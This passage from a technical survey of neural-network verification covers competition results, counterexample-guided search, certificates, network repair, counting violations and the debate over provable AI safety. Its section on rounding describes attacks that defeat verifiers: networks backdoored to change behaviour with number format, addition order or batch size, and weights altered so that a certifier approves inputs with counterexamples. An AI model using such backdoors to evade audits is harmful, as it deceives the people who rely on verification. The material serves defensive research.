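Many of the methods described so far end by sending a violation query to a solver, so they work only when the solver can answer it. The main public record of solver performance is VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. Some teams submit tools, others submit networks and constraints, and the organisers run every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost. In 2026, ten of the thirteen tools ran on a machine with one graphics card.

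### Competition results

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner and colleagues report these results for the main, "regular" track:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools ranked | 7 | 13 |
| Benchmarks | 16 | 24 |
| Queries | 2,699 | 3,373 |
| Solved by α,β-CROWN | 2,575 (95%) | 3,164 (94%) |
| Solved by the runner-up | 2,437 (90%) | 3,108 (92%) |
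| Solved by PyRAT, in third place | 2,092 (78%) | 2,679 (79%) |

The track had only 12 benchmarks the year before (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*). Seven of the benchmarks added in 2026 had been in the less popular "extended" track in 2025, so the winner's share held steady on a broader set of problems.

Each benchmark's proposer sets its time limits, which in 2026 averaged about 2.4 minutes per query and ranged from 20 seconds for a small text classifier to about 20 minutes for the largest image network. The text classifier has 128 ReLU nodes and accounts for 1,080 of the queries. Without those queries, α,β-CROWN's share falls from 94 to 91 percent.

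These shares don't estimate how often a solver would succeed on a network picked at random. Tool developers vote on which benchmarks to include and can tune their tools to them. On the other hand, some benchmark designers remove easy queries in advance. For CIFAR-100, for instance, they dropped every image that plain CROWN could verify.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, provides a baseline for judging how much the advanced techniques add. It searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, then tries to prove the constraint with CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, without splitting the problem into cases. It solved 1,551 queries, or 46 percent. The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, splits cases and runs on a graphics card. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the organisers counted none of its answers as wrong.

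### Disputed results

Most competition queries have no known correct answer in advance. If one tool reports "safe" and another "unsafe", the organisers accept the "unsafe" answer only if its counterexample is valid. A tool that wrongly reports "safe" therefore receives no penalty if no tool finds a counterexample.

On a 2026 benchmark of small vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported all 200 queries safe and earned full marks, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 safe. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find an attack, so few counterexamples were available to expose a mistake. ACT made ten errors on other benchmarks. It may have a much better method for transformers, or some of its proofs may be wrong, and the competition results aren't enough to tell which.

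In 2025, the organisers credited the tool NNV with 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN with 29 counterexamples on the same 200 CIFAR-100 queries. The two tools therefore received credit for contradictory answers on at least 19 queries. The cause was rounding, which can make a counterexample work on one machine and narrowly fail on another. When Kaulen and colleagues scored the results again with a tolerance of one millionth on the output, NNV's score on that benchmark fell from 100 to 0, and the number of errors across all tools rose from 62 to 495.

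As a compromise, the 2026 rules require a counterexample to satisfy the input conditions exactly but still award points if its output misses a violation by at most 0.0001. Such a near miss can't overturn another tool's proof. The organisers counted 1,135 errors that year. One tool, Agate, made 955 of them, which its developer blames on a late bug in how the tool wrote out counterexamples.

### No solver is best everywhere

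König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, took the position of a user who runs each tool with its default settings. They tested eight solvers on 79 image classifiers, asking whether any change of at most 0.012 to each pixel could alter the label, with a limit of one hour per query. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, gives these counts for the solvers that use graphics cards, on ReLU networks:

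| Solver | Handwritten digits (2,500 queries) | Colour photographs (2,500 queries) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 1,639 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 2,332 |
| At least one of the three | 2,308 | 2,364 |

BaDNB came last on digits and first on photographs, where it solved 250 queries that neither of the other two solvers could. Of the 2,364 photograph queries that at least one solver solved, 2,262 had counterexamples, so BaDNB's lead there came mostly from finding counterexamples.

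The five solvers that ran on ordinary processors differed even more. One of them, nnenum, solved 1,754 digit queries but only 76 photograph queries, and no photograph query was solved by all five. Some gaps have mundane causes. For example, most of the digit queries that the solver Neurify missed came from networks whose image format it couldn't read.

Running several solvers side by side helps. Running Neurify and VeriNet for half an hour each solved 963 photograph queries, compared with 915 for an hour of Neurify alone and 841 for an hour of VeriNet alone. The study used tool versions from around 2022, so the exact ranking is out of date.

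### What makes a query easy

**Few undecided ReLUs.** The ReluSplitter benchmark raises the number of undecided ReLUs without changing what the network computes. If z always lies between 1 and 3, for example, then

*ReLU(z) = ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2.*

The ReLU on the left is always active, while both on the right are undecided. In 2026 the benchmark mixed original and rewritten networks. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 queries, but SuperSimple, which can't split, solved 52. So difficulty depends on how a function is written as well as on the function itself.

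Solvers can verify some large networks when the inputs barely vary, because few ReLUs can then switch between active and inactive. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether an indoor robot's classifier keeps its label when the camera moves very slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre, which is far less than a robot's camera shakes. On networks with up to 7.4 million parameters, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of these constraints and found violations of six.

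**Training for verifiability.** Some training methods penalise a network for loose bounds as well as for wrong answers. In one 2026 benchmark, α,β-CROWN ran on six image classifiers trained this way, with 10,000 test images for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds. It settled 95 percent of the 60,000 queries.

The method reduces accuracy. For changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the two classifiers of small colour photographs classified only about 57 percent of unaltered images correctly, and the solver could prove that the label stayed correct for about 35 percent. For changes of up to 2/255, a wider network was more accurate than a narrower one (85.4 against 83.5 percent), but the solver proved a smaller share of its images (60.3 against 66.0 percent) and timed out more than twice as often.

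### The largest networks

This table gives α,β-CROWN's 2026 results on some of the largest networks and some of the hardest benchmarks:

| Network | Parameters | Constraint | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Label survives small changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image generator with a distance detector | up to 68 million | Detected distance of a generated vehicle matches the requested one | 8 | 12 | 1 |
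| Two-level lattice networks | up to 67 million | Output stays on one side of a limit | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Photograph classifier with 200 classes | 3.6 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with 1-bit weights | up to 1.8 million | Label survives changes of 1 to 15 brightness levels | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | up to 76,000 | Label survives changes of 1/255 per pixel | 123 | 0 | 77 |

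A network's size alone is a poor predictor of whether a solver can verify it. The solver that handles VGG16 can fail on a transformer with 76,000 parameters, even though VGG16 is about 1,800 times as large. The transformer is harder partly because attention multiplies unknown quantities together, and partly because its benchmark leaves out the easy images. The VGG16 proofs also cover only 18 queries, each about small changes to one photograph. VGG16 is still far smaller than modern language models. Even the small ones in Kaneko's backdoor experiments are at least 50 times larger.

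The competition now also includes queries that compare two runs of a network. In a new benchmark on the monotonicity of ACAS Xu networks, four tools found violations in all 50 queries, with a limit of about 100 seconds per query. Finding a violation is easier than proving that none exists, so this result doesn't show that the tools could prove monotonicity for networks that have it.

### Counterexample-guided search

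All of these queries have one quantifier block. For "there exists p such that for all x", a common approach is to alternate between two searches, each with one block:

1. Propose a value for p that satisfies the conditions collected so far. If none exists, the statement is false.
2. Ask a verifier for an x that defeats this p. If none exists, p is a solution.
3. Otherwise, add the condition that p must also work for this x, and return to step 1.

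Computer scientists call this *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*. In the earlier repair problem, engineers must keep the maximum network's output at or below 1.5 by lowering the output weight w on the second ReLU from 1. They want to lower w as little as possible, so step 1 always proposes the largest w that the conditions allow.

| Round | Proposed w | Counterexample (x₁, x₂) | Output | New condition |
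|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0, 1.6) | 1.6 | 1.6w ≤ 1.5, so w ≤ 0.9375 |
| 2 | 0.9375 | (0, 2) | 1.875 | 2w ≤ 1.5, so w ≤ 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | none | | |

The search ends with w = 0.75. Two counterexamples were enough to stand in for infinitely many inputs.

The same search can also run forever. At w = 1, any x₂ above 1.5 gives a counterexample when x₁ = 0. Suppose the verifier always returns the midpoint of the range of violations. It first returns x₂ = 1.75, which lowers w to about 0.857, then 1.875, which lowers it to 0.8, then 1.9375, and so on. The proposed w approaches 0.75 but never reaches it. If the verifier returns the worst violation instead, it gives x₂ = 2 at once, and the search ends in the second round.

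If p has finitely many possible values, the search always ends, because every round excludes at least the current proposal. With weights limited to one decimal place, even a search that uses the midpoint verifier proposes 1, then 0.8, then 0.7, and 0.7 works.

When p is real-valued and restricted to a bounded set, the search is guaranteed to end if the verifier reports only violations of at least some tolerance ε > 0. Suppose moving p by a distance r changes the output by at most L·r. Each earlier proposal failed by at least ε on some counterexample, and a new proposal must satisfy the constraint on that same counterexample, so the two proposals are at least ε/L apart. Only finitely many points this far apart fit in a bounded set. The final p may still violate the constraint by less than ε, so one tightens the limit by ε beforehand.

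The number of proposals can be finite but very large. If each unknown ranges from 0 to 1 and any two proposals must differ by at least 0.1 in some unknown, there can be up to 11 proposals with one unknown and about 26 billion with ten.

Finite choices have the same problem. Let p and x be patterns of n black or white pixels, and require p to differ from x in at least one pixel. No p works for all x, but the only counterexample to a given p is x = p, which eliminates just that p. The search must therefore try all 2ⁿ patterns before it can stop, which is more than a billion for 30 pixels. As with trigger detection, better proposals can't remove this difficulty in general unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

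The proposal step also gets harder as the search goes on. Each counterexample adds another copy of the network to the conditions, so after 100 rounds the solver has to find one p that works in all 100 copies.

### Certificates for controllers

VerSAILLE needed someone to supply an invariant, but counterexample-guided search can look for one automatically, in the form of a *barrier certificate*. This is a function B of the system's state that meets three conditions:

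- B is at most 0 in every starting state.
- B is above 0 in every unsafe state.
- If B is at most 0 in a state, it is still at most 0 after the controller's next action.

The states where B is at most 0 then form an invariant. A *Lyapunov function* V proves that the system settles at a target. V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step. For a controller that halves the error x at each step, V(x) = |x| works, and two ReLUs can compute it.

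In both cases, the question is whether there exists a function that satisfies the conditions for all states. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which a learner trains a small network to satisfy the conditions on sample states. A verifier then checks all states and returns any counterexample, which guides the next round of training.

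*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that pairing an imprecise learner with an exact verifier works on many different problems, though it calls the pairing unintuitive. The tool FOSSIL automates this approach. The learner doesn't have to be reliable, because any certificate that passes the verifier's check is a proof. *LLM2Cert* (2026) replaces the learner with a language model and checks its proposals with an SMT solver or the proof assistant Lean.

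A failed search for a certificate doesn't show whether the controller is safe. The controller may be unsafe, the certificate network may be too small, or training may have got stuck.

The 2026 competition included two benchmarks that test the checking step. In each, the designers combined the controller, the certificate and a model of the system's motion into one network, so that an ordinary verifier could read it.

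| Benchmark | State variables | Average limit | Proved | Violated | Tools that solved every query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for several control tasks | 2–6 | 90 s | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Lyapunov function for a drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | 27 s | 68 | 12 | 2 |

The safety benchmark includes certificates from before and after fine-tuning. Its results split evenly between proofs and violations, as one would expect if fine-tuning had repaired the certificates, but Ladner and colleagues don't report results separately for the two groups. In the drone benchmark, each query covers only a randomly chosen ring of states around the target. The benchmark also replaces the drone's real equations of motion with a small ReLU network, so a proof applies to that approximation.

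Neither benchmark measures how often the whole search succeeds or how long it takes. Six variables is also few, since a drone that also moves sideways and turns needs twelve. Faster checking speeds up the search because the loop repeats the check. In 2025, α,β-CROWN's developers reported that a new way of discarding solved parts of the input set cut the time to verify Lyapunov functions by more than half. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies CROWN-style bounds to a related kind of certificate, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial for control engineers.

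### Repairing networks

Repairing a network is a problem of the form "there exist new weights such that, for all inputs x, the safety constraint holds". Teuber and colleagues ran a version of the counterexample-guided loop by hand when they retrained their cruise-control network on the violations they had found.

In 2023, Boetius, Leue and Sutter proved that such a loop always ends for some simpler models, such as linear regression, and found a general setting in which it may not. They did not settle whether it always ends for neural networks, although common verifiers worked well enough for repair in their experiments.

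Other tools avoid the loop by restricting what may change. In 2020, Goldberger and colleagues looked for the smallest change to one layer that corrects a network on a finite list of inputs. The values entering that layer are known, so the unknown weights don't multiply other unknowns. If only the output layer changes, a linear program finds the smallest repair. For an earlier layer, a network verifier can search for the weights as it would search for an input.

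Sotoudeh and Thakur extended this in 2021 to infinite sets of inputs. They split the set into regions on which the network is linear. On such a region, the output is highest at a corner, so it is enough to impose the constraint at the corners. In the example above, the line x₁ = x₂ divides the input box into two regions with five corners between them:

| Corner (x₁, x₂) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (0, 2) |
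|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 1 | w | 2w | 2w |

All five outputs are at most 1.5 exactly when w ≤ 0.75, so solving a single linear program gives the same answer as the three rounds of search.

Changing a weight in an earlier layer could move the boundary between the regions. Sotoudeh and Thakur prevent this by using the old weights to decide which ReLUs are active and the new weights only to compute values, so the repaired network must store both sets. The number of regions also limits the method, so in their experiments they repaired an ACAS Xu network on two-dimensional slices of its input space.

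APRNN, a 2023 method by Tao and colleagues, repairs a network by changing its weights but not its structure. It makes the network linear on each set that needs repair, so checking the set's corners is enough. The repair takes polynomial time in the number of corners, but a box's corner count doubles with each dimension, from 32 in five dimensions to 2⁷⁸⁴ for a box around a 784-pixel image. Requiring the network to be linear on these sets can also rule out repairs that would have worked.

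If any of these linear programs has a solution, the repair is guaranteed to work on the inputs it covers. It may still cause new errors on other inputs, so engineers have to measure accuracy again.

### Solvers for nested formulas

General-purpose solvers can take a nested formula directly. They differ in which operations they allow and in how exact their answers are.

*Quantifier elimination* returns a condition on the outer unknown that describes every solution. For the repair example, it would return "w ≤ 3/4", whereas counterexample-guided search returns one value. The standard method for polynomials, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, dates from 1975. It handles any nesting of quantifiers and gives exact answers, but in practice it often fails beyond a handful of variables. An encoding with one variable for every ReLU node is far too large for it.

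For formulas without products of unknowns, the SMT solvers Z3 and cvc5 use an improved form of counterexample-guided search. The values of x that defeat a proposal form ranges, and the solvers can add the condition for an end of such a range instead of for the single x that the search found. In the repair example, this would replace x₂ = 1.75 with x₂ = 2. A linear formula has only finitely many possible ends, written as expressions in the outer unknowns, so the search always finishes, though it may need a very large number of rounds.

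The solver dReal also accepts exponentials, sines and other smooth functions, if every variable has a bounded range. It divides the ranges into smaller and smaller boxes and discards those that can't contain a solution. It returns either "unsatisfiable", which means that the original conditions have no solution, or "δ-satisfiable", which means that a solution exists once every condition is loosened by a small amount δ.

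This avoids the problem of exact ties. The sum σ(x) + σ(−x) always equals 1, so with a limit of 1.001 and δ = 0.0001, dReal must return "unsatisfiable", which proves the constraint. With a limit of exactly 1, it may return "δ-satisfiable" even though no violation exists.

In 2018, Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao extended dReal to "there exists, for all" formulas by adding a counterexample-guided loop. In 2019, Chang, Roohi and Gao used dReal as the verifier while training neural controllers together with Lyapunov functions. The number of boxes dReal must search can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so it suits systems with few state variables and small networks. Bound propagation scales better to large networks because it doesn't search over every hidden activation.

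### How well worst-case complexity predicts the results

One benchmark in the 2026 competition turns random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables into ReLU networks, much as the NP-hardness proofs do. Four tools solved all 100 queries, with about 100 seconds allowed for each. This is consistent with the theory, since ordinary SAT solvers handle random formulas of this size easily, but it shows that instances taken from a hardness proof can be easy at the sizes people test.

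Solvers find violations more easily than proofs, which reflects the difference between NP and co-NP. Three tools, NNV, n2v and ACT, found the satisfying assignment for all 50 satisfiable formulas, but between them proved only one of the 50 unsatisfiable formulas to be unsatisfiable. Across the whole regular track, SuperSimple found 85 percent as many violations as α,β-CROWN but only 27 percent as many proofs.

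The theory also predicts that networks with few inputs are easier. The two-level lattice networks have two inputs, and five tools solved all 32 queries about them. One of them, SobolBox, relies on sampling and so can't prove anything, but its answers on this benchmark matched the others'. The image generators have five inputs, and two tools settled 20 of 21 queries. For images with thousands of inputs, the results depend much more on how much each pixel may change and how the network was trained, factors that the complexity classes don't include.

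Evidence about the second quantifier block is weaker. The successes come from problems with few state variables, or from repairs that replace "for all" with a short list of corners. That fits the prediction that alternation makes verification harder, but these problems also differ from the competition's queries in other ways. The competition has no queries with two blocks because VNN-LIB can't express them. A fair test would run the same networks and input sets with and without the extra block.

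## What does a proof of no violation establish about a deployed system?

When a solver reports that a query is unsatisfiable, it has proved a theorem about a formula. The theorem applies to a deployed system only if the system computes the function that the formula describes and its inputs come from the stated set. Even then, the theorem rules out a harm only if the constraint describes that harm correctly.

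### Rounding in the deployed network

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, while the deployed program rounds its results as it runs. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this difference can invalidate proofs. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, and five programs that all compute the same kind of convolutional layer. Their attack has three steps:

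1. Take an image that the verifier has proved robust, and darken it until the proof only just succeeds.
2. Find the allowed change that brings the darkened image closest to getting a different label.
3. Add tiny random changes, of at most 0.0000002 per pixel at a time, until rounding errors tip the label over.

They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on all five programs and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The program with the largest rounding errors accounted for 32 of the successes. However, they had chosen images at the edge of what the verifier could prove.

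For ordinary images the risk looks much smaller. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified certifier that computes with exact fractions. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the gap between two scores can change. If the winning score leads by m, and m > L·ε, no change of size up to ε can alter the label. On three normally trained image classifiers, Murray searched around the certified test images and found no counterexample at the usual values of ε, between 0.141 and 0.3. A separate search found counterexamples only when ε was about 0.000002 or less.

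An attacker who supplies the weights can exploit rounding much more effectively. Murray added one million to every node in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic the two changes almost exactly cancel. But near one million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 1/16 apart, so 1,000,000 + 0.03 rounds to 1,000,000, and subtracting the million leaves 0. The altered classifier was still 98.33 percent accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. Murray found counterexamples for 24 of the approved images. On a classifier of small colour photographs, the same method produced counterexamples for 370 images, or 7.9 percent of those certified.

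### Networks that react to their environment

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used rounding differences to activate backdoors in neural networks. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, so a node that computes it can activate a backdoor in one format and not the other. One of their digit classifiers was right on 98.11 percent of test images in 64-bit arithmetic and on 0.11 percent in 32-bit arithmetic.

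Another backdoor depends on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. In PyTorch on a graphics card, the network with this backdoor scored 0.11 percent when it processed one image at a time and 98.11 percent when it processed ten at a time.

All ten verifier set-ups in the study missed the backdoor that depends on the number format. They also missed one whose trigger node adds 512 ones, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³. The result in that order is 512, but if 2⁵³ is added before the ones, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. None of the environments that Szász and colleagues tried used an order that triggers this backdoor, but the network file does not rule one out.

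With a fixed number format and a fixed order of additions, the violation query stays in NP, as Alsmann and colleagues showed for linear constraints. If the order can vary, the query becomes "there exist an input x and an order of additions for which the constraint fails". It remains in NP because it still has one quantifier block and an order is short enough to write down. But checking a single input against all possible orders may no longer be easy, since Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order that gives the smallest sum is NP-hard.

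Jia and Rinard reject proving robustness for ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the rounding error fits inside that gap. Murray computes a bound D on the effect of rounding over all the allowed inputs, and requires m − D > L·ε. With this requirement, the share of test images that were both certified and correctly classified fell only slightly for the digit classifier, from 95.40 to 95.31 percent, but from 35.95 to 27.52 percent for the colour photographs. The method correctly certified nothing on the networks with the added million. It assumes standard rounding and does not yet cover hardware that fuses several operations into one.

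In integer arithmetic, the order of additions doesn't affect the result, provided that no sum overflows. One can also verify the program's code instead of an idealised network. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested general software verifiers this way in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. They show why this is needed with the activation function SoftSign, z/(1 + |z|), which never decreases as z increases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. According to Murray, their largest network has 170,000 parameters, and the verifiers solved few of the queries.

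### Proof certificates

A verifier can also be wrong about the real-valued network because of a bug or its own rounding errors. For "safe" answers, Marabou's proof trees are certificates that a much simpler program can check.

In the tree for the maximum network with the limit at 2.1, one leaf covers the case where the first ReLU is active. It contains the equations y − h₁ − x₂ = 0 and h₁ − x₁ + x₂ = 0. Its certificate is the pair of weights (1, 1), so the checker adds each equation once and gets y − x₁ = 0. This rules out a violation, which needs y > 2.1, because x₁ is at most 1 and y − x₁ would therefore have to exceed 1.1. The *Farkas lemma* guarantees that such weights exist whenever linear constraints contradict one another.

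Real certificates are large because Marabou also records every bound it derives. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, found that ACAS Xu proofs contained about 302,000 lists of weights on average. They remove derived bounds that aren't used in any contradiction, and some that are used but unnecessary. If Marabou had derived x₁ ≤ 0.9 in the example, the checker wouldn't need it, since the original bound x₁ ≤ 1 already gives a contradiction.

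This reduced the average ACAS Xu proof to about 53,000 lists. Without pruning, Marabou solved 123 of 180 queries and ran out of memory on the other 57. With only the unused bounds removed, it solved 151 and timed out on the other 29.

The proof checker must also be trustworthy, and Marabou's original checker uses floating-point numbers. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) wrote a replacement that uses exact arithmetic and proved its central step correct. They left a correctness proof of the whole checker to future work. On 90 queries about a small robot's navigation network, the new checker took about 106 seconds per proof, compared with 0.05 seconds for the original. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), solvers that give probabilistic guarantees do not yet have proof certificates.

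Certificates do not solve the problem of rounding in the deployed network. Murray's counterexamples contradicted the results of a formally verified certifier that made no rounding errors of its own. *TorchLean* (2026) defines networks, 32-bit arithmetic and certificate checkers together in the proof assistant Lean. Applying its results to a particular chip still requires the separate assumption that the chip follows that arithmetic.

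### From the network to the harm

A network receives numbers that other code has prepared. The strong-right constraint for ACAS Xu covers intruders between 0.2 and 0.4 radians to the left. If the surrounding program supplied degrees by mistake, the same numbers would mean intruders almost straight ahead, but the proof would still hold. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* calls the difference between real quantities and a network's numbers the *embedding gap*. A network verifier shows only that the network meets its constraint. A full argument must also show that the constraint means what it should once the conversion code is included, and that the whole program is then safe.

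The gap can also produce false alarms. If a program encodes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, users often let the solver search all the values in between, because restricting each such input to 0 or 1 adds an "or" that makes the query slower. A proof still covers both real answers, but a counterexample at 0.97 doesn't correspond to any real input. For images, the proof also depends on how faithfully a generator or detector represents the real inputs.

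People may disagree about which constraint a system should satisfy. Suppose that half of one group of defendants reoffend and a fifth of another do. A classifier flags 80 percent of the reoffenders in each group, and 80 percent of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. It wrongly flags 20 percent of the non-reoffenders in the first group but only 5 percent in the second. Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that, in general, an imperfect classifier can't equalise all three rates when the groups reoffend at different rates. A solver can check a classifier against any chosen definition of fairness, but the choice of definition can't be settled by mathematics alone.

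Open-ended systems such as chatbots have no agreed formula for harm. A specification can require that a filter program accept every reply, but it then includes the filter's mistakes. Whether instructions for growing bacteria are harmful depends on who reads them and what that person does next, and neither appears in the text.

### Counting violations

A verifier also gives the same answer for a tiny fault as for a large one. It reports the maximum network as "unsafe" both when the limit is 1.5 and a quarter of the allowed inputs violate the constraint, and when the limit is 1.999 and only 0.05 percent do.

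The *violation rate* is the share of allowed inputs that violate the constraint. Calculating it means counting counterexamples. This problem belongs to #P (pronounced "sharp P"), the class of problems where the task is to count an NP problem's solutions. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) proves that counting counterexamples is #P-hard for networks with 1-bit weights. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) shows that it is #P-complete for general networks whose inputs come from a finite grid.

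Marzari and colleagues rely on the 2017 reduction from 3-SAT, whose test for 0 and 1 was flawed. Sälzer and Lange's corrected network gives the same result because each of its violations corresponds to exactly one satisfying assignment.

#P-hard problems are probably much harder than violation queries. Seinosuke Toda proved that an oracle for #P would let a polynomial-time algorithm solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. Exact counting is hard even without ReLUs, when one linear program answers the violation query. Dyer and Frieze proved in 1988 that it is #P-hard to calculate exactly what share of a box makes a single weighted sum exceed a limit.

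To count exactly, Marzari and colleagues keep splitting the input box until every part is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. A slanted boundary between safe and unsafe inputs cuts through a huge number of small boxes, so this quickly becomes impractical. Their approximate method works as follows:

1. Sample some violations and split the box so that about half of them fall on each side.
2. Keep one side at random and repeat, s times in all, until an exact count is feasible.
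3. Multiply the count by 2ˢ, then divide by a safety factor 2^β.

Each violation survives the s random choices with probability 2⁻ˢ, so before the safety factor the estimate is right on average, however uneven the splits. The probability that the reduced estimate exceeds the true count is at most 2^(−β). Taking the lowest of t independent estimates lowers this to 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, it is 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8 percent. Applying the method to the safe inputs gives an upper bound on the violation rate. (Marzari and colleagues state 99 percent confidence for the whole interval, but either end can fail, so the guarantee is about 98.4 percent.)

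| Network | Inputs | Exact count | Approximate interval | Time for interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network | 2 | 20.78%, in 234 minutes | 19.7–22.6% | 42 minutes |
| Small test network | 10 | Not finished in 24 hours | 74.25–77.23% | 300 minutes |
| ACAS Xu network 2.1 | 5 | Not finished in 24 hours | 0.45–5.01% | 246 minutes |
| ACAS Xu network 2.7 | 5 | Not finished in 24 hours | 2.35–5.22% | 240 minutes |

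For rates of this size, plain sampling works better. A million uniformly random inputs are enough to estimate any violation rate to within about 0.16 percentage points with 99 percent confidence, and an ACAS Xu network can process them in seconds.

Sampling fails when violations are very rare and the estimate of their frequency has to be within a given factor of the truth. Such an estimate must be zero exactly when there are no violations, so it also answers the violation query. Baluta and colleagues point out that, for this reason, no randomized polynomial-time method can guarantee such an estimate unless NP equals RP, a class of problems with fast randomized algorithms.

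The tool NPAQ provides this stronger guarantee with a probability the user chooses, but it can take a long time. It divides the possible solutions at random into small groups, has a SAT solver list the solutions in one group, and multiplies that count by the number of groups to estimate the total. It solved 97.1 percent of 1,056 queries within 24 hours each, on networks with 1-bit weights and at most 51,410 parameters.

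Marzari and colleagues suggest reading the violation rate as the probability of an unsafe action. That is correct only if real inputs are spread evenly over the box and no attacker chooses them, as with random testing.

### The debate over guarantees for advanced AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending formal guarantees to much more capable systems. In their framework, a *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may be a bound on a probability. They argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to justify high confidence that a system is safe, as safety-critical industries already do.

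In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that proof is the only path to controllable advanced AI. They propose that an AI write a program, or extract one from a trained network, along with a proof that the program meets its specification, rather than people verifying a huge network directly. People would run the program only if a small, trusted checker accepted the proof. The proposal relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. If NP and co-NP differ, some safe networks have no short proof of safety, but a developer can discard those and keep a system that has one.

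Andrew Dickson disputed the programme in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing mainly that proofs give certainty about symbols, while the most serious threats involve a physical world that nobody can model precisely enough. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, would require a reliable model of how it affects the human body.

Supporters reply that a world model can allow a range of outcomes instead of predicting everything, and that a monitor can switch to a simple backup when observations fall outside that range. The guarantee in the cruise-control proof by Teuber and colleagues has no time limit, but it holds only while the car in front keeps a constant speed. A monitor could detect when that car brakes, though possibly too late to avoid a crash. For a pathogen, nobody knows what range of outcomes would be wide enough to be safe and narrow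 enough to be useful.

The lack of a formula for harm raises a similar difficulty. Supporters would begin with tasks that have measurable limits, such as keeping a power grid's voltage within bounds. That is a good answer for those tasks, but it leaves out general-purpose assistants, whose possible harms are much harder to list.

The objection with the best reply is that solvers are far from handling the largest language models. Developers can instead verify a system's outputs, or a small component that can block them. AI can also do much of the work of writing proofs. Murray developed the formal proofs for the rounding bounds with Claude Code and ChatGPT, and audited the definitions and main theorem statements. The method still requires a world model that covers the consequences of the output. A world model may cover the consequences of a plan for a power grid, but it usually can't cover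 those of advice to a person.

Dickson also argues that a proof about a physical machine isn't portable. Anyone can check a proof about code, but a proof about a device also depends on the device's condition, which someone has to keep inspecting. Tegmark and Omohundro propose tamper-resistant hardware that runs only approved programs. The backdoors that Szász and colleagues describe support Dickson's point even without tampering, because the same weights behaved differently when only the number of images processed at once changed.

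Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds work on this approach through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed. Research published by late 2026 supplies some of what such guarantees need, including Desmartin and colleagues' proof checker, *TorchLean*'s formal model of 32-bit arithmetic and Murray's rounding bounds. These reduce the risk of errors in solvers and arithmetic, but none provides a world model or a definition of harm for a general-purpose AI system.
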